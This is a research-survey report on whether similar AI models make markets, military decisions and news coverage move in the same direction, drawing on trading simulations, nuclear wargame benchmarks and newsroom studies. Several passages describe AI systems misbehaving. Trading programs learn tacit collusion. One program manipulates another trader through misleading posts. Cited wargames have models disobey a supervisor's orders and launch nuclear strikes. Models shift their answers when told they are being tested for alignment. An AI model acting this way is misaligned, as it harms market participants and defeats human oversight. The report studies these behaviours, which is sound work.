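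Ross and colleagues also found that models from the same company were not significantly more alike, and concluded that buying from more companies would not address the main cause of correlation. But the eight models included two from each of four companies, so at most three of the 21 pairs shared a developer, which is too few to rule out a difference.

A remainder isn't necessarily a mistake either, because a model also produces one when it buys for a good reason that analysts have given it. The researchers don't report whether the remainders shrank as models became more capable, so they haven't shown that better models raise the risk floor.

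### Better prices, until the commentary is false

The team then built a market with one asset. Its true value began at $100, jumped to $120 after a third of the 100 rounds, and fell to $90 after another third. Some traders were copies of one LLM, and the rest bought and sold at random. Each LLM trader received the recent prices, its own holdings and an imperfect signal of the asset's true value.

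The more LLMs there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. When LLMs made up the whole market, the models that responded most strongly to mispricing did best:

| Model | Strength of response to mispricing | Average gap between price and true value |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | $1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | $1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | $2.10 |

Sonnet is the most capable of the three on general tests, but it traded the most cautiously and left the largest error. Similar behaviour helped here because the models agreed on something roughly true. Their task was easy, though, because they received a signal of what a share was worth, which real traders don't, and they competed against random traders.

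In a second experiment, every LLM read eight comments in every round, all claiming that the signal overstated the asset's value by 25–30%. If a signal of $120 is 25% too high, the asset is worth only $96, so a trader who believes the comments will sell at $100. But the signal was accurate, so selling pushed the price further from the asset's true value. This error grew with the share of LLMs, and with only LLMs in the market it was five to seven times what random traders alone produced.

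When the comments were mixed and harmless, every LLM order pushed the price in the right direction. With the false comments, 68% of Gemini's orders did so, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's. Volatility rose with the share of LLMs even when the comments were harmless, though prices could still be more accurate on average.

Besides spreading a rumour, the false comments told the agents to disregard the signal and trade on a lower figure. The comments continued in every round, and no source contradicted them. A real market would probably contain some traders who hadn't read or didn't believe the comments and could profit by buying the underpriced asset. The agents also couldn't move their money into something else, because there was only one asset.

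Each market contained copies of one LLM, so the experiment couldn't test whether a mixture would resist false information better. The researchers also didn't stop the comments to see whether the price recovered. A price that stayed low would have been evidence of a self-sustaining belief. Instead, the researchers supplied the error again each round and chose its direction. The result shows how someone who controls a shared source of information could steer AI traders, which is a different danger from a consensus that forms without anyone directing it.

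### Why automated advisers sell together

Kohli's simulation, published in October 2026, suggests that the rules around an AI model can matter more than the model's opinions. Its agents manage the savings of many clients. Each agent forms a view of the market, chooses investments, checks the client's risk and trades. The simulation draws its market returns from 33 years of real data on 20 large US companies.

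Half the agents in the model aim to keep volatility below a target. If volatility doubles from the target level, these agents halve their shareholdings. Under another rule, 30% of agents halve a client's holdings after a loss of more than 15%. Clients also talk to their agents more after large market moves, which leads to more trading at the same moments.

Each rule protects the individual client, but together they can set off a spiral. Selling lowers prices and raises volatility, which tells other agents to sell. In a simple version of the model, suppose every 1% fall causes enough selling to push prices down by another k%, where k is below 1. The total fall is then:

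total fall = initial fall / (1 − k)

A 2% fall becomes 4% if k is 0.5 and 40% if k is 0.95. In the full model, each extra sale has less effect on the price than the one before, which limits spirals.

Kohli measured the worst 1% of five-day market falls that the agents' selling caused. These falls were at least 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5%, and 2.16% when they managed 15%. Agents that checked risk daily and traded at once caused 1.5 to 1.9 times as much of this selling as an older kind of automated adviser that had the same opinions but reviewed each client once a month.

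#### When relying on one model matters

One company accounts for about 80% of chatbot use worldwide. Kohli calculates that, with this much concentration, any number of AI advisers provide the equivalent of about two independent opinions. Yet market-wide selling was no worse when all the agents used one provider than when they used many. Most of their opinions were about which shares to prefer, so clients sold one company's shares to buy another's, and the overall market barely moved. Shared opinions did lead clients to crowd into the same shares, which distorted individual share prices.

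When one provider's model went wrong, the market fell further if that provider supplied a larger share of the agents. Kohli gave agents a falsely pessimistic view for five days. When only the largest provider's agents received it, the market fell by 1.05% if that provider supplied 80% of all agents, 0.67% if it supplied 40%, and 0.19% if it was one of ten equal providers. When every provider's agents received it, the market fell by about 1.2–1.3%, regardless of the number of providers.

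The effect of agreement depends on what the models agree about. If they all favour oil companies, money moves around within the stock market, but it leaves the market if they all rate shares in general as overpriced.

#### Which remedies worked

Kohli compared several remedies in otherwise identical simulations:

| Remedy | Change in the worst market-wide selling |
|---|---|
| Divide clients equally among ten providers | No measurable change |
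| Make advice more personal | 3–6% more |
| Add random variation to agents' opinions | Up to 12% more |
| Spread each trade over five or ten days | 24% or 36% less |
| Give clients' risk rules different settings | 43–52% less |
| Limit agents' trading when they all trade the same way | 27–59% less |
| Combine slower trading, varied rules and a limit | 63% less |

The tightest limit on trading applied on more than half of all days, which would make it hard to use in practice. In the combined remedy, the limit applied on only 0.7% of days, because the other changes had already prevented most of the selling. The combined remedy had no measurable cost to clients, and it reduced the worst selling by 59–70% under 14 alternative sets of assumptions.

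The best remedy also depended on the rule that caused the selling. Varying the settings helped most with volatility targets, because agents with identical settings all respond to a turbulent market in the same way. Slower trading helped most with the rule that halves holdings after a loss.

When Kohli replayed the crash of early 2020 with AI agents managing 10% of the market, the market fell about 8.6 percentage points further. In a replay of the slower 2008 crisis, the low point was no deeper than without them, because the agents sold early and had begun to buy again before the market reached bottom. This is further evidence that AI agents can make markets more fragile without steering them, since the same rules made one crash worse and only changed the timing of the other.

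The agents in this model follow fixed rules and are not LLMs. Kohli based the similarity of their opinions partly on Ross and colleagues' estimate, so the two studies don't confirm each other on that point. The model leaves out investors who might buy at low prices during a wave of selling or sell early because they expect one. Kohli also had to assume what share of the market agents manage, because there is almost no data on their real trading.

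### Whether AI traders follow the herd

If investors took advice from LLMs, they might herd less, and herding is an old cause of bubbles and crashes. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic herding experiments with LLMs in place of people. The LLMs relied mostly on their own information and followed the crowd less than people had.

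The result changed when the researchers guided the LLMs to maximise profit, as a real trading firm presumably would. The LLMs then herded in cases where following others was rational. Suppose a company is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and each trader has private information that is right 70% of the time. Two traders have bought after getting good news, and a third gets bad news. The bad news cancels out one piece of good news, which leaves a 70% chance that the company is sound. If the price hasn't risen yet, the third trader should buy too, but then anyone watching can't tell that this trader got bad news.

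Other experiments also find that LLMs are less prone to bubbles than people, but not immune. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), markets of LLMs usually settled near an asset's true value in a type of experiment where human traders tend to produce booms and crashes. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) found that LLMs were about as imperfectly rational as people but less varied. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes a simulation of up to 1,000 investors in which spreading optimism created a self-fulfilling bubble. It also cites evidence that models copy analysts' ratings when shown them.

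The choice of model also affects herding. In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026), most simulated traders changed strategy based on evidence about what worked, but Qwen agents with a tendency to herd switched to the majority's strategy sooner and on weaker evidence.

#### Two hundred agents and live prices

AI agents can all buy the same share without following one another. In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 agents $100,000 each in pretend money and let them trade at live US prices for seven days in October 2026. The agents ran on four recent models and were split into groups of ten. In some groups the agents worked in isolation, and in others they could read one another's messages or notes.

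All 50 agents that ran on Claude Opus 5.5 bought shares in the chipmaker TSMC, including the ten that had no contact with one another. Five of those ten bought at the same price in the same second. A common model and common news were enough to produce these matching trades, though an observer who saw only the trades might have suspected coordination.

Communication increased the similarity in some groups. Excluding a fund that tracks the whole market, isolated DeepSeek agents had an average of 14% of their money in the same investments as one another. In DeepSeek groups that communicated, the figure was 30–40%. The difference was clearest in the timing of sales. In isolated groups, 14–53% of sales came within half an hour of another member's sale of the same share, compared with 40–91% in groups that communicated.

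A queue determined which agents started late enough each morning to read another agent's new message, so the researchers could partly separate influence from coincidence. Reading a message made an agent more likely to reuse its wording but had no detectable effect on the agent's trades that morning. Trading rules spread more slowly than wording. One Opus agent proposed halving an investment in chipmakers if it lagged the market in a particular way, and all ten members of its group adopted the rule within a few days. Agents in the same group also warned one another against all making the same bet, and set different selling prices.

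One episode resembles the imagined false report about a strait. A DeepSeek agent mistook a retrospective news item about a March attack on US soldiers for news of a new attack, and used it to justify holding energy shares. Two other agents soon repeated the claim. A fourth checked it and published a correction within eight minutes of the original note. The first agent received the correction the next day, but its notes still described a new attack when the study ended.

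The agents' orders were not real and could not move prices, so the study doesn't show whether their shared trades would have led to more of the same trades. It also covered only one week of trading, with one group for each combination of model and form of communication.

### Keeping prices favourable without an agreement

AI traders can also learn to collude. 凤凰网 describes a simulation by researchers at the Wharton business school in which trading programs gradually learned to manipulate prices by responding to one another's trades, without ever communicating. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has warned that autonomous agents could collude (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

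For example, two funds might know that a share is underpriced. If both buy slowly, the price stays low for longer and each makes $10 million a week. If only one buys fast, it makes $14 million and the other makes $4 million. If both buy fast, they make $6 million each.

Suppose that whenever one fund buys fast, the other does the same for the next three weeks. The first fund then makes $14 million in the first week and $6 million in each of the next three, for a total of $32 million. It would have made $40 million over the same four weeks by buying slowly. A program that tries both approaches and keeps the more profitable one will learn to buy slowly. The people who sell to the funds then get a worse price, even though neither fund has proposed a deal.

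This is closer to steering than a crash is. The price stays away from its true value for longer, and if one fund breaks the pattern, the other's response makes it profitable to return to it. This can happen without anyone choosing it. But the funds don't share a mistaken belief, and may not use similar models. Each knows what the share is worth and profits from other people's ignorance. A third fund could also disrupt this pattern by buying fast.

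An AI trader might instead learn to influence what others believe. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a program that controlled an LLM posting on a simulated social network. The program learned to use the posts to mislead another trader that followed public mood, and raised its own profit by about 50%. Outwitting another trader this way is hard if everyone is part of one consensus.

### Steering, fragility or better prices

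The simulations give good evidence that AI traders can improve prices when their information is accurate, and that shared rules or shared false information can make markets more fragile. They give little evidence that similar models would steer a market by themselves. None of these experiments measured the effect of AI on a real price.

Steering a market through a shared bias would also require a large share of its money. In the earlier example, where every trader was a biased AI agent, the price settled $10 above its true value of $120. Suppose instead that AI agents are only a fraction *a* of the traders, and that the others know the true value and respond just as strongly to mispricing. The average bias is then *a* times as large, so the price settles at $120 + $10 × *a*. The price would be only 50 cents too high if the agents made up 5% of the market, and $5 too high if they made up half.

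The calculation is reassuring only if the other traders judge value independently. Many people judge an asset partly by its price, so if AI raised the price, they might conclude that the asset was worth more. Others might get their estimates from the same models. An analyst who asks an LLM what a share is worth and then places the order by hand should be counted on the AI side, although a survey would record the decision as human.

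## Evidence from military decision-making

Armed forces publish little that could show whether AI is pushing their decisions in one direction. The evidence comes from official announcements, reporting on the 2026 war with Iran, and experiments in which LLMs advise or play imaginary leaders.

### What armed forces use AI for

US forces now use AI for paperwork, intelligence, planning and target selection. The Department of Defense has agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on its classified networks. More than 1.3 million of its personnel used the department's own AI platform, GenAI.mil, in five months.

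Much of the military's use of AI is for office work. In October 2026 the Pentagon announced a pilot that uses AI to help manage classified information (Lawrence, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, 2026). One official quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) refuses to see any work that staff haven't run through AI at least once. Another complained that the government's tools were so limited that a task that took four hours with them took 20 minutes with a commercial model at home.

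Other uses are closer to combat. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes contracts that paid four AI companies to build prototypes for warfighting, intelligence, logistics and decision-making. Tucker (2026) reports in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* that a newer tool uses AI agents to offer commanders fresh target options "within seconds".

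The best-known system is Maven, from the software company Palantir, which analyses satellite and drone images, radar data and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes on Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it helped the opening attack hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or more than one every 90 seconds.

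DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, as saying that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. But a former US official told O'Connor that operators have very little time to check that a target is legitimate, and people in a hurry may defer to a machine's advice.

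Two attacks show how AI can contribute to a person's deadly decision. In Syria in 2019, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and a commander then called in a strike that killed two men and maimed a third. Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that the survivor said they were farm workers on their way home. On the first day of the Iran war, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. O'Connor cites media reports that attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its findings.

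Neither case is evidence of a consensus among models. Maven's role in Syria was to recognise objects in images, which involves no opinion about strategy. Outdated intelligence about a school could mislead any model or person.

The Pentagon has also become less dependent on a single model. Anthropic's models were the first on its classified networks, but Anthropic refused to loosen its limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the department labelled the company a supply chain risk. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. By then, Maven's users had moved to ChatGPT and Grok, which also joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). In October, Toh and Mullins wrote in *The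 Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (2026) that it was still unclear whether the military had adequately replaced Anthropic's Claude.

This switch could serve as a natural experiment. If a model's leanings influence which targets officers choose, their choices should have changed when Maven's model did. Testing this would require classified records, so outside researchers rely on simulations.

### The first simulated wars

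Early experiments raised concerns about escalation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes a 2024 study in which Rivera and colleagues tested five LLMs. In each simulation, one LLM played eight countries for 14 days, choosing from 27 kinds of action that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. Every model escalated, with no predictable pattern. The worst was a version of GPT-4 that had not learned from people's ratings of its answers.

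Another 2024 study, by Lamparth and colleagues, compared LLMs with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with the details of the scenario. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* also cites later experiments in which models disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes. In those experiments, better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

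These studies showed that LLMs could be dangerous advisers, but they tested few models and did not focus on whether different models gave the same advice.

### Eight models and 151 nuclear dilemmas

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, made that comparison on a much larger scale. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios on four subjects:

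- Escalation: whether a nuclear-armed state in a crisis should hold back, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons.
- Arms control: whether to cooperate with an agreement that limits nuclear weapons.
- Non-proliferation: how strongly to intervene against another state's nuclear programme.
- Proliferation: whether to pursue nuclear weapons.

The researchers varied which real country made the decision and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Four American and four Chinese models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses. The researchers then compared every pair of models on each subject.

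| Subject | Scenarios | Pairs of models that differed significantly (of 28) | Prompts where all five runs agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | 76 | 27 | 43% |
| Arms control | 25 | 10 | 65% |
| Non-proliferation | 25 | 5 | 63% |
| Proliferation | 25 | 0 | 99% |

The models differed most on escalation. They chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of responses, and both of these models are Chinese. Nearly all of these choices were threats, and no model chose to use nuclear weapons in 2% or more of its responses. Escalation may stand out partly because it had three times as many scenarios as the other subjects and more options, which makes small differences easier to detect.

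A model's behaviour on one subject did not reliably predict its behaviour on another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. Country of origin was also a poor predictor, since the most and least escalatory models were both Chinese.

However, the eight models came close to a real consensus on proliferation. At least 99% of each model's answers advised against pursuing nuclear weapons, whichever country was asking. If governments in Seoul, Kyiv and Brasília each consulted a different model on this question, they would probably get the same advice. Most governments already give one another this advice, so the models may just be repeating a widely held norm. The benchmark has no correct answers and no human responses for comparison.

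The models also shared a tendency to treat some countries differently. They chose nuclear options in 31% of responses when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, in otherwise identical scenarios. Seven of the eight models chose them most often for North Korea. The pattern may reflect real differences in policy. But analysts sometimes predict a rival's behaviour by asking what they would do in its place. If several allies used LLMs for this, they could all overestimate or underestimate the same country.

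### Why unstable answers weaken a consensus

To steer armed forces, a consensus would have to lead them to the same decision repeatedly. The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. On 24% of escalation prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The figure was 42% for DeepSeek, the least consistent model. Two ministries that asked the same model the same question could therefore receive very different advice, as could one ministry that asked twice.

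A shared leaning is still possible despite this instability. Suppose a model gives one answer to a question 85% of the time. The chance that five runs all give that answer is 44% (0.85⁵), close to the benchmark's 43%, but the chance that at least three of them do is 97%. Organisations that each asked the model repeatedly and took the majority answer would therefore nearly always get the same one.

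The experiment also made the answers more random than necessary. A setting called temperature controls how readily a model picks less likely words, and Jensen and colleagues set it to 1, which allows considerable variation. They also shuffled the order of the options each time. An armed force could probably get more consistent advice from a model by using a lower temperature and a standard form for its questions.

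### Different styles and a shared blind spot

Models that behave differently can still neglect the same option. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in all.

On every turn, each side announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

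The models had distinct styles. Claude Sonnet 4 usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but often went further once the conflict turned nuclear. Gemini 3 Flash was unpredictable at every level and was the only model to choose all-out nuclear war deliberately. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline that it lost all four it played against other models. With a deadline, it escalated sharply and won six of eight.

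Yet no model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. The models' most accommodating choice was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of their actions. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks.

An AI adviser's style affects how hard it pushes and when, but a blind spot removes an option from the discussion. A president with three advisers that share a blind spot might hear a hawk, a gambler and a cautious diplomat argue without any of them suggesting a compromise. Their disagreement could make the blind spot harder to notice, because the president would seem to have heard every side. Buying models from several companies wouldn't help if all the models had the same blind spot.

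The blind spot may come from the game rather than the models, since every model was playing to win as the leader of a superpower. No people played the same games, so nobody knows how often people would have conceded. Models can evidently suggest a compromise when they are not trying to beat an opponent. When Jensen and colleagues let models write their own answers to some arms-control questions, 14 of 24 responses rejected the listed options, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

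### How easily the advice changes

Elbaum and Panter argue that the alarm about escalation was premature, because users can reduce escalation with simple changes. They repeated part of the 2024 experiment with a small model from the French company Mistral. Asking the model to think about ways to de-escalate before it acted cut its average escalation score by 57%, and lowering the temperature almost to zero cut the score by 48%. With the de-escalation instruction, the model took no nuclear actions.

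The tests covered only one model, with ten simulations for each change, and some escalation remained. The lower temperature also made the results less varied. A setting that reduces escalation could therefore also make copies of a model behave more alike, which would remove some of the instability that weakens a consensus.

One sentence can also move many models in the same direction. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models from 13 developers to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The scenarios varied the chance of success, public support, military and civilian casualties, and economic cost. The chance of success mattered most for 17 of the 20 models.

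Chupilkin then added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". All 20 models became less willing to start a war, and their average score fell from 20.7 to 7.3. Civilian casualties became the most important factor for 12 models, up from three, mainly because public support and the chance of success mattered less. The models did share a priority, but it was easy to change. If armed forces gave all their models the same instructions, one sentence could shift them all at once.

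Language affects some models' decisions more than others'. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models play a board game in which they could destroy an opponent that could not retaliate. Even when they were already certain to win, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and two Chinese models launched a nuclear strike in every English run. Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese, but the four models that always launched in English changed little with language.

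Two of those four, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also tested in the nuclear benchmark, where they almost never chose to use nuclear weapons. In the instructions, Touchent told the models that their leaders expected them to win and did not mention civilians. A model's answers in one game are therefore weak evidence of how it would advise a real government, because the instructions would be different again.

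### When rivals use similar models

Rivals that use similar AI models could understand each other better. Before a navy announces that it will "suspend passage" through a strait, it could ask its own model how the announcement sounds. If the model interprets it as a blockade, and the rival navy uses a similar model, the first navy has a good reason to reword it. Payne also found that GPT-5.2 tended to assume that its opponents reasoned as it did. It therefore expected restraint from Claude, often wrongly. The assumption would have been more accurate against a copy of GPT-5.2.

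Such predictions can fail when circumstances change. GPT-5.2 held back in games without deadlines, and its opponents in the games with deadlines wrongly expected it to do the same. On the final turn of two games, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would show restraint, just before GPT-5.2's escalation ended in all-out nuclear war. In both games, accidents in the simulation had pushed the escalation further than GPT-5.2 chose.

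Even an accurate prediction may not keep the peace. If each side correctly expects the other to attack, each has a reason to attack first. Payne's three games between copies of the same model ended very differently:

| Players | First nuclear step | Length of game |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| Two copies of GPT-5.2 | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Two copies of Gemini 3 Flash | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

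When two copies of Claude played each other, they treated each other's threats as credible, and both escalated instead of backing down. In the GPT-5.2 game, neither copy went beyond nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert. But each model played itself only once, and the Claude and GPT-5.2 games used different scenarios. Claude's was about a rising power challenging a declining one, which may have encouraged escalation.

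Similar models on opposing sides could either escalate or calm a conflict. Suppose a hawkish model answers each provocation with one 1.2 times as large, while a cautious model's answer is only 0.7 times as large. After each side has responded once, the original provocation has been multiplied by both sides' numbers, which gives 1.44 for two hawkish models and 0.49 for two cautious ones.

| Rivals | Change after each side responds once | Size after five such exchanges, starting from 10 |
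|---|---|---|
| Two hawkish models | 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 | about 62 |
| One of each | 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 | about 4 |
| Two cautious models | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | about 0.3 |

When rival countries use the same model, an escalation spiral speeds up if the model is hawkish and ends sooner if it is cautious. If every country used the same model, no rivalry would have a cautious side to make up for the other's aggression. Making a widely used model more cautious would then have unusually large benefits, and making it slightly more aggressive could be unusually dangerous.

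The 2024 simulations also used one model for all the countries in each run, and the countries escalated. But the researchers didn't compare those runs with ones that mixed different models, so sharing a model may not have caused the escalation.

Speed could make any escalation harder to stop. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that rivals may mistake an error for a deliberate act, and that automation can leave people less time to check. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that faster decisions could weaken safeguards such as hotlines between governments. If two systems exchange ten moves while a president waits for a call to connect, the leaders may act too late even if both want peace.

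None of these experiments showed that similar models would steer armies towards war. To test that, researchers would have to interrupt a confrontation with a truce, then see whether the models returned to the same level of hostility and whether a different pair of models would do the same.

### Secrecy, private data and opposed aims

Rival armed forces often have more reason than banks or newsrooms to reach different conclusions. They keep their best information from each other, so the same model can give them different answers, just as it can for two banks with different records. One country may know from an intercepted message that a naval exercise will end tomorrow, while the other sees only ships gathering near a strait. If both rely on the same public reports, however, their assessments are more likely to agree.

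Militaries may also use versions of a model that the public never sees. Biddle reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) that the Pentagon wanted a tool from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates". Military models could therefore behave differently from the models tested in public experiments. They could also become more like one another if every supplier removed the same restraints.

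Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. Two enemies can't compare their assessments to find shared errors, and neither would know that a similar model had recommended the other's preparations for war.

Opposed aims are the clearest obstacle to a single consensus. A model that advises both sides in a war may give them the same estimate of each army's strength, but it should still advise one side on how to hold a bridge and the other on how to take it. This obstacle is weaker when both sides share an aim, such as avoiding nuclear war. If the model never proposes a concession to either side, the two governments could miss a compromise that both would have accepted.

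## Evidence from news production, ranking and AI answers

Newspapers publish most of what they produce, so researchers can study AI's effect on news more easily than its effect on military decisions. Journalists use AI to research, write and edit. Search engines and social networks use it to rank what people see. Chatbots answer questions that people might otherwise have looked up on a news site.

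Using AI to write, rank or summarize news could narrow what readers see. If ten newspapers use similar models to rewrite a navy's announcement that it will "suspend passage" through a strait, all ten might call it a closure. A ranking system might then put one of those articles at the top of everyone's feed, and a chatbot might merge all ten into one answer without indicating that they share an origin. But AI can also tailor the news to each reader, which would split audiences. An investor might read about oil prices while a sailor's family reads about the risk of war.

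Studies of AI and news measure reach, accuracy or sameness, and a finding about one is weak evidence about the others. For example, two chatbots can both be unreliable without making the same mistakes.

### How much news AI writes

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, used Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, to check 186,507 online articles published by 1,528 US newspapers between June and September 2025. Pangram classed 5.2% as AI-generated and another 3.9% as a mix of human and AI writing. False alarms probably added little to these figures, since Pangram flagged only five of 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022.

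The share of articles that used AI was 1.7% at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. It was over 15% at papers owned by Boone Newsmedia and under 1% at those owned by Hearst. By subject, AI use was highest for weather (27.7%) and much lower for war and conflict (4.3%), where a false consensus could do the most harm. *Echoes of Automation* (2025) also found that AI-written text had become more common since ChatGPT's release, especially in local news.

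Newspapers are very different from the wider web. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports, based on a sample of 55,400 pages, that about half of new English-language web articles since early 2025 have been primarily AI-generated.

The number of AI-written articles doesn't measure their influence, however. A hundred AI-written weather reports probably matter less than one AI-written news agency report about a strait, if a hundred newspapers reprint it.

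Russell and colleagues also checked the accuracy of 100 AI-generated and 100 human-written articles. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 41% of the AI-generated articles and 5% of the human-written ones. In another sample of 200 articles that Pangram had flagged, 96.5% of the authors did not disclose any use of AI. An editor who sees the same claim in two newspapers therefore usually can't tell whether a model wrote both articles.

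### The sameness that came before AI

Long before LLMs, newspapers printed near-identical stories because they bought them from the same news agencies. Johansen and Baumann (2025), in *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information*, measured this effect in 104,761 Danish articles from 2022, before newsrooms widely used generative AI. They grouped the articles by topic and used software to score the similarity of articles within each topic, with 1 as the maximum.

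The average similarity was 0.838. It fell to 0.762 without articles that relied on Ritzau, the Danish national news agency. About half of the difference came from topics that newspapers covered mainly with agency copy. On the remaining topics, similarity was 0.797 with agency copy and 0.762 without it.

Johansen and Baumann then replaced between 10% and 50% of the articles with LLM rewrites of other articles on the same topic. The rewrites made coverage more varied where agency copy had made it uniform, but more uniform where there was no agency copy. In the latter case, they raised similarity by 0.019 to 0.044, compared with the 0.035 that agency copy had added on the same topics. AI rewriting might therefore homogenise the news about as much as a wire service does, but mainly where newspapers don't already depend on one.

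The extra variety came with more omissions. When journalists adapted an agency article, they left out 11.8% of the people, places and organisations it named, while an LLM adapting the same articles left out 25.4%. Ten rewrites of the navy's announcement could each use different words and all omit who had issued it.

The researchers had told the models to make their articles different, and removing that instruction cut the gain in variety by about half. When one model repeatedly rewrote articles, including its own earlier ones, coverage stayed more varied than the original in all three rounds tested. But when half the articles were replaced each round, similarity first fell to 0.809 and then rose to 0.821, because the AI articles resembled one another and their number grew.

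Shared ownership is another long-standing reason news outlets publish similar material. Advance Publications, for example, often runs the same articles in several of its US newspapers. Carragher and Carley (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, identified the owners of 9,761 news sites and estimated how much traffic each owner received. In the median country of the 42 with the best data, traffic was as concentrated as if about six owners had split it equally. A reader who checks a story on three websites may be relying on a single company's work, whether or not that company uses AI.

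### Words have changed more than variety has

News published since ChatGPT's launch contains more of the words that LLMs use unusually often. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, had an OpenAI model complete sentences from older news stories and identified words it used far more often than the journalists had. Verbs like "emphasize" were among them in 24 languages. Between 2020–21 and 2023–24, the top 20 of these words in each language became 15.1% more common in the news on average, while a set of comparison words became 4.5% less common.

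The use of LLMs in news writing did not clearly make the news less varied. *Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization* (Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich, 2025) compared about 30,000 English-language articles from 2018 with a similar number from 2024. The share of words typical of LLMs rose from 0.23% to 0.35%. Two of the three measures of vocabulary variety barely changed, and the third rose.

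*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) analysed 379,583 articles from Patch, a network of US local news sites, and found that the complexity of their writing varied less after ChatGPT's launch. But the amount of AI-written text did not significantly predict this decline in variation, and the data ended only a year after the launch. *More Aligned, Less Diverse* (2026) found that English news text had changed little, even though newer LLMs write with less variety than older ones.

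All four studies measured language rather than how newspapers frame events. Two articles can both "emphasize" the danger in a strait while one blames the navy and the other its rivals.

### What reaches the journalist and the reader

AI can also narrow the news before anyone starts writing, by determining which sources a journalist finds. Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, interviewed 16 media professionals in Europe and Asia. One had stopped searching Google one query at a time and now used AI to get a first understanding of a story. The interviewees worried mostly that personalized news would trap readers in echo chambers, and they treated omissions by their own AI tools as technical faults.

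In one test, the researchers asked three AI systems about a German factory's permit to extract groundwater, which the investigative newsroom CORRECTIV had reported on. None of the three found the right figures, although the article was freely available. GPT-6 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 said they couldn't find them, and Gemini 3 gave false ones. All three answered correctly once they had the article's web address. Reporters at three newspapers who relied on these systems could therefore all miss the same investigation without printing the same mistake. The researchers tested only four such cases, too few to show how common this is.

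Yu and colleagues also had four models rewrite 12 news articles for five audiences, such as young people who get news from social media and older people who listen to the radio. Using two sets of instructions, the models produced 480 versions. None lost the article's main idea through an omission, but the models kept only 71–80% of the facts that a researcher and a journalist had judged essential. Telling the models to preserve the meaning raised this share by only three to nine percentage points.

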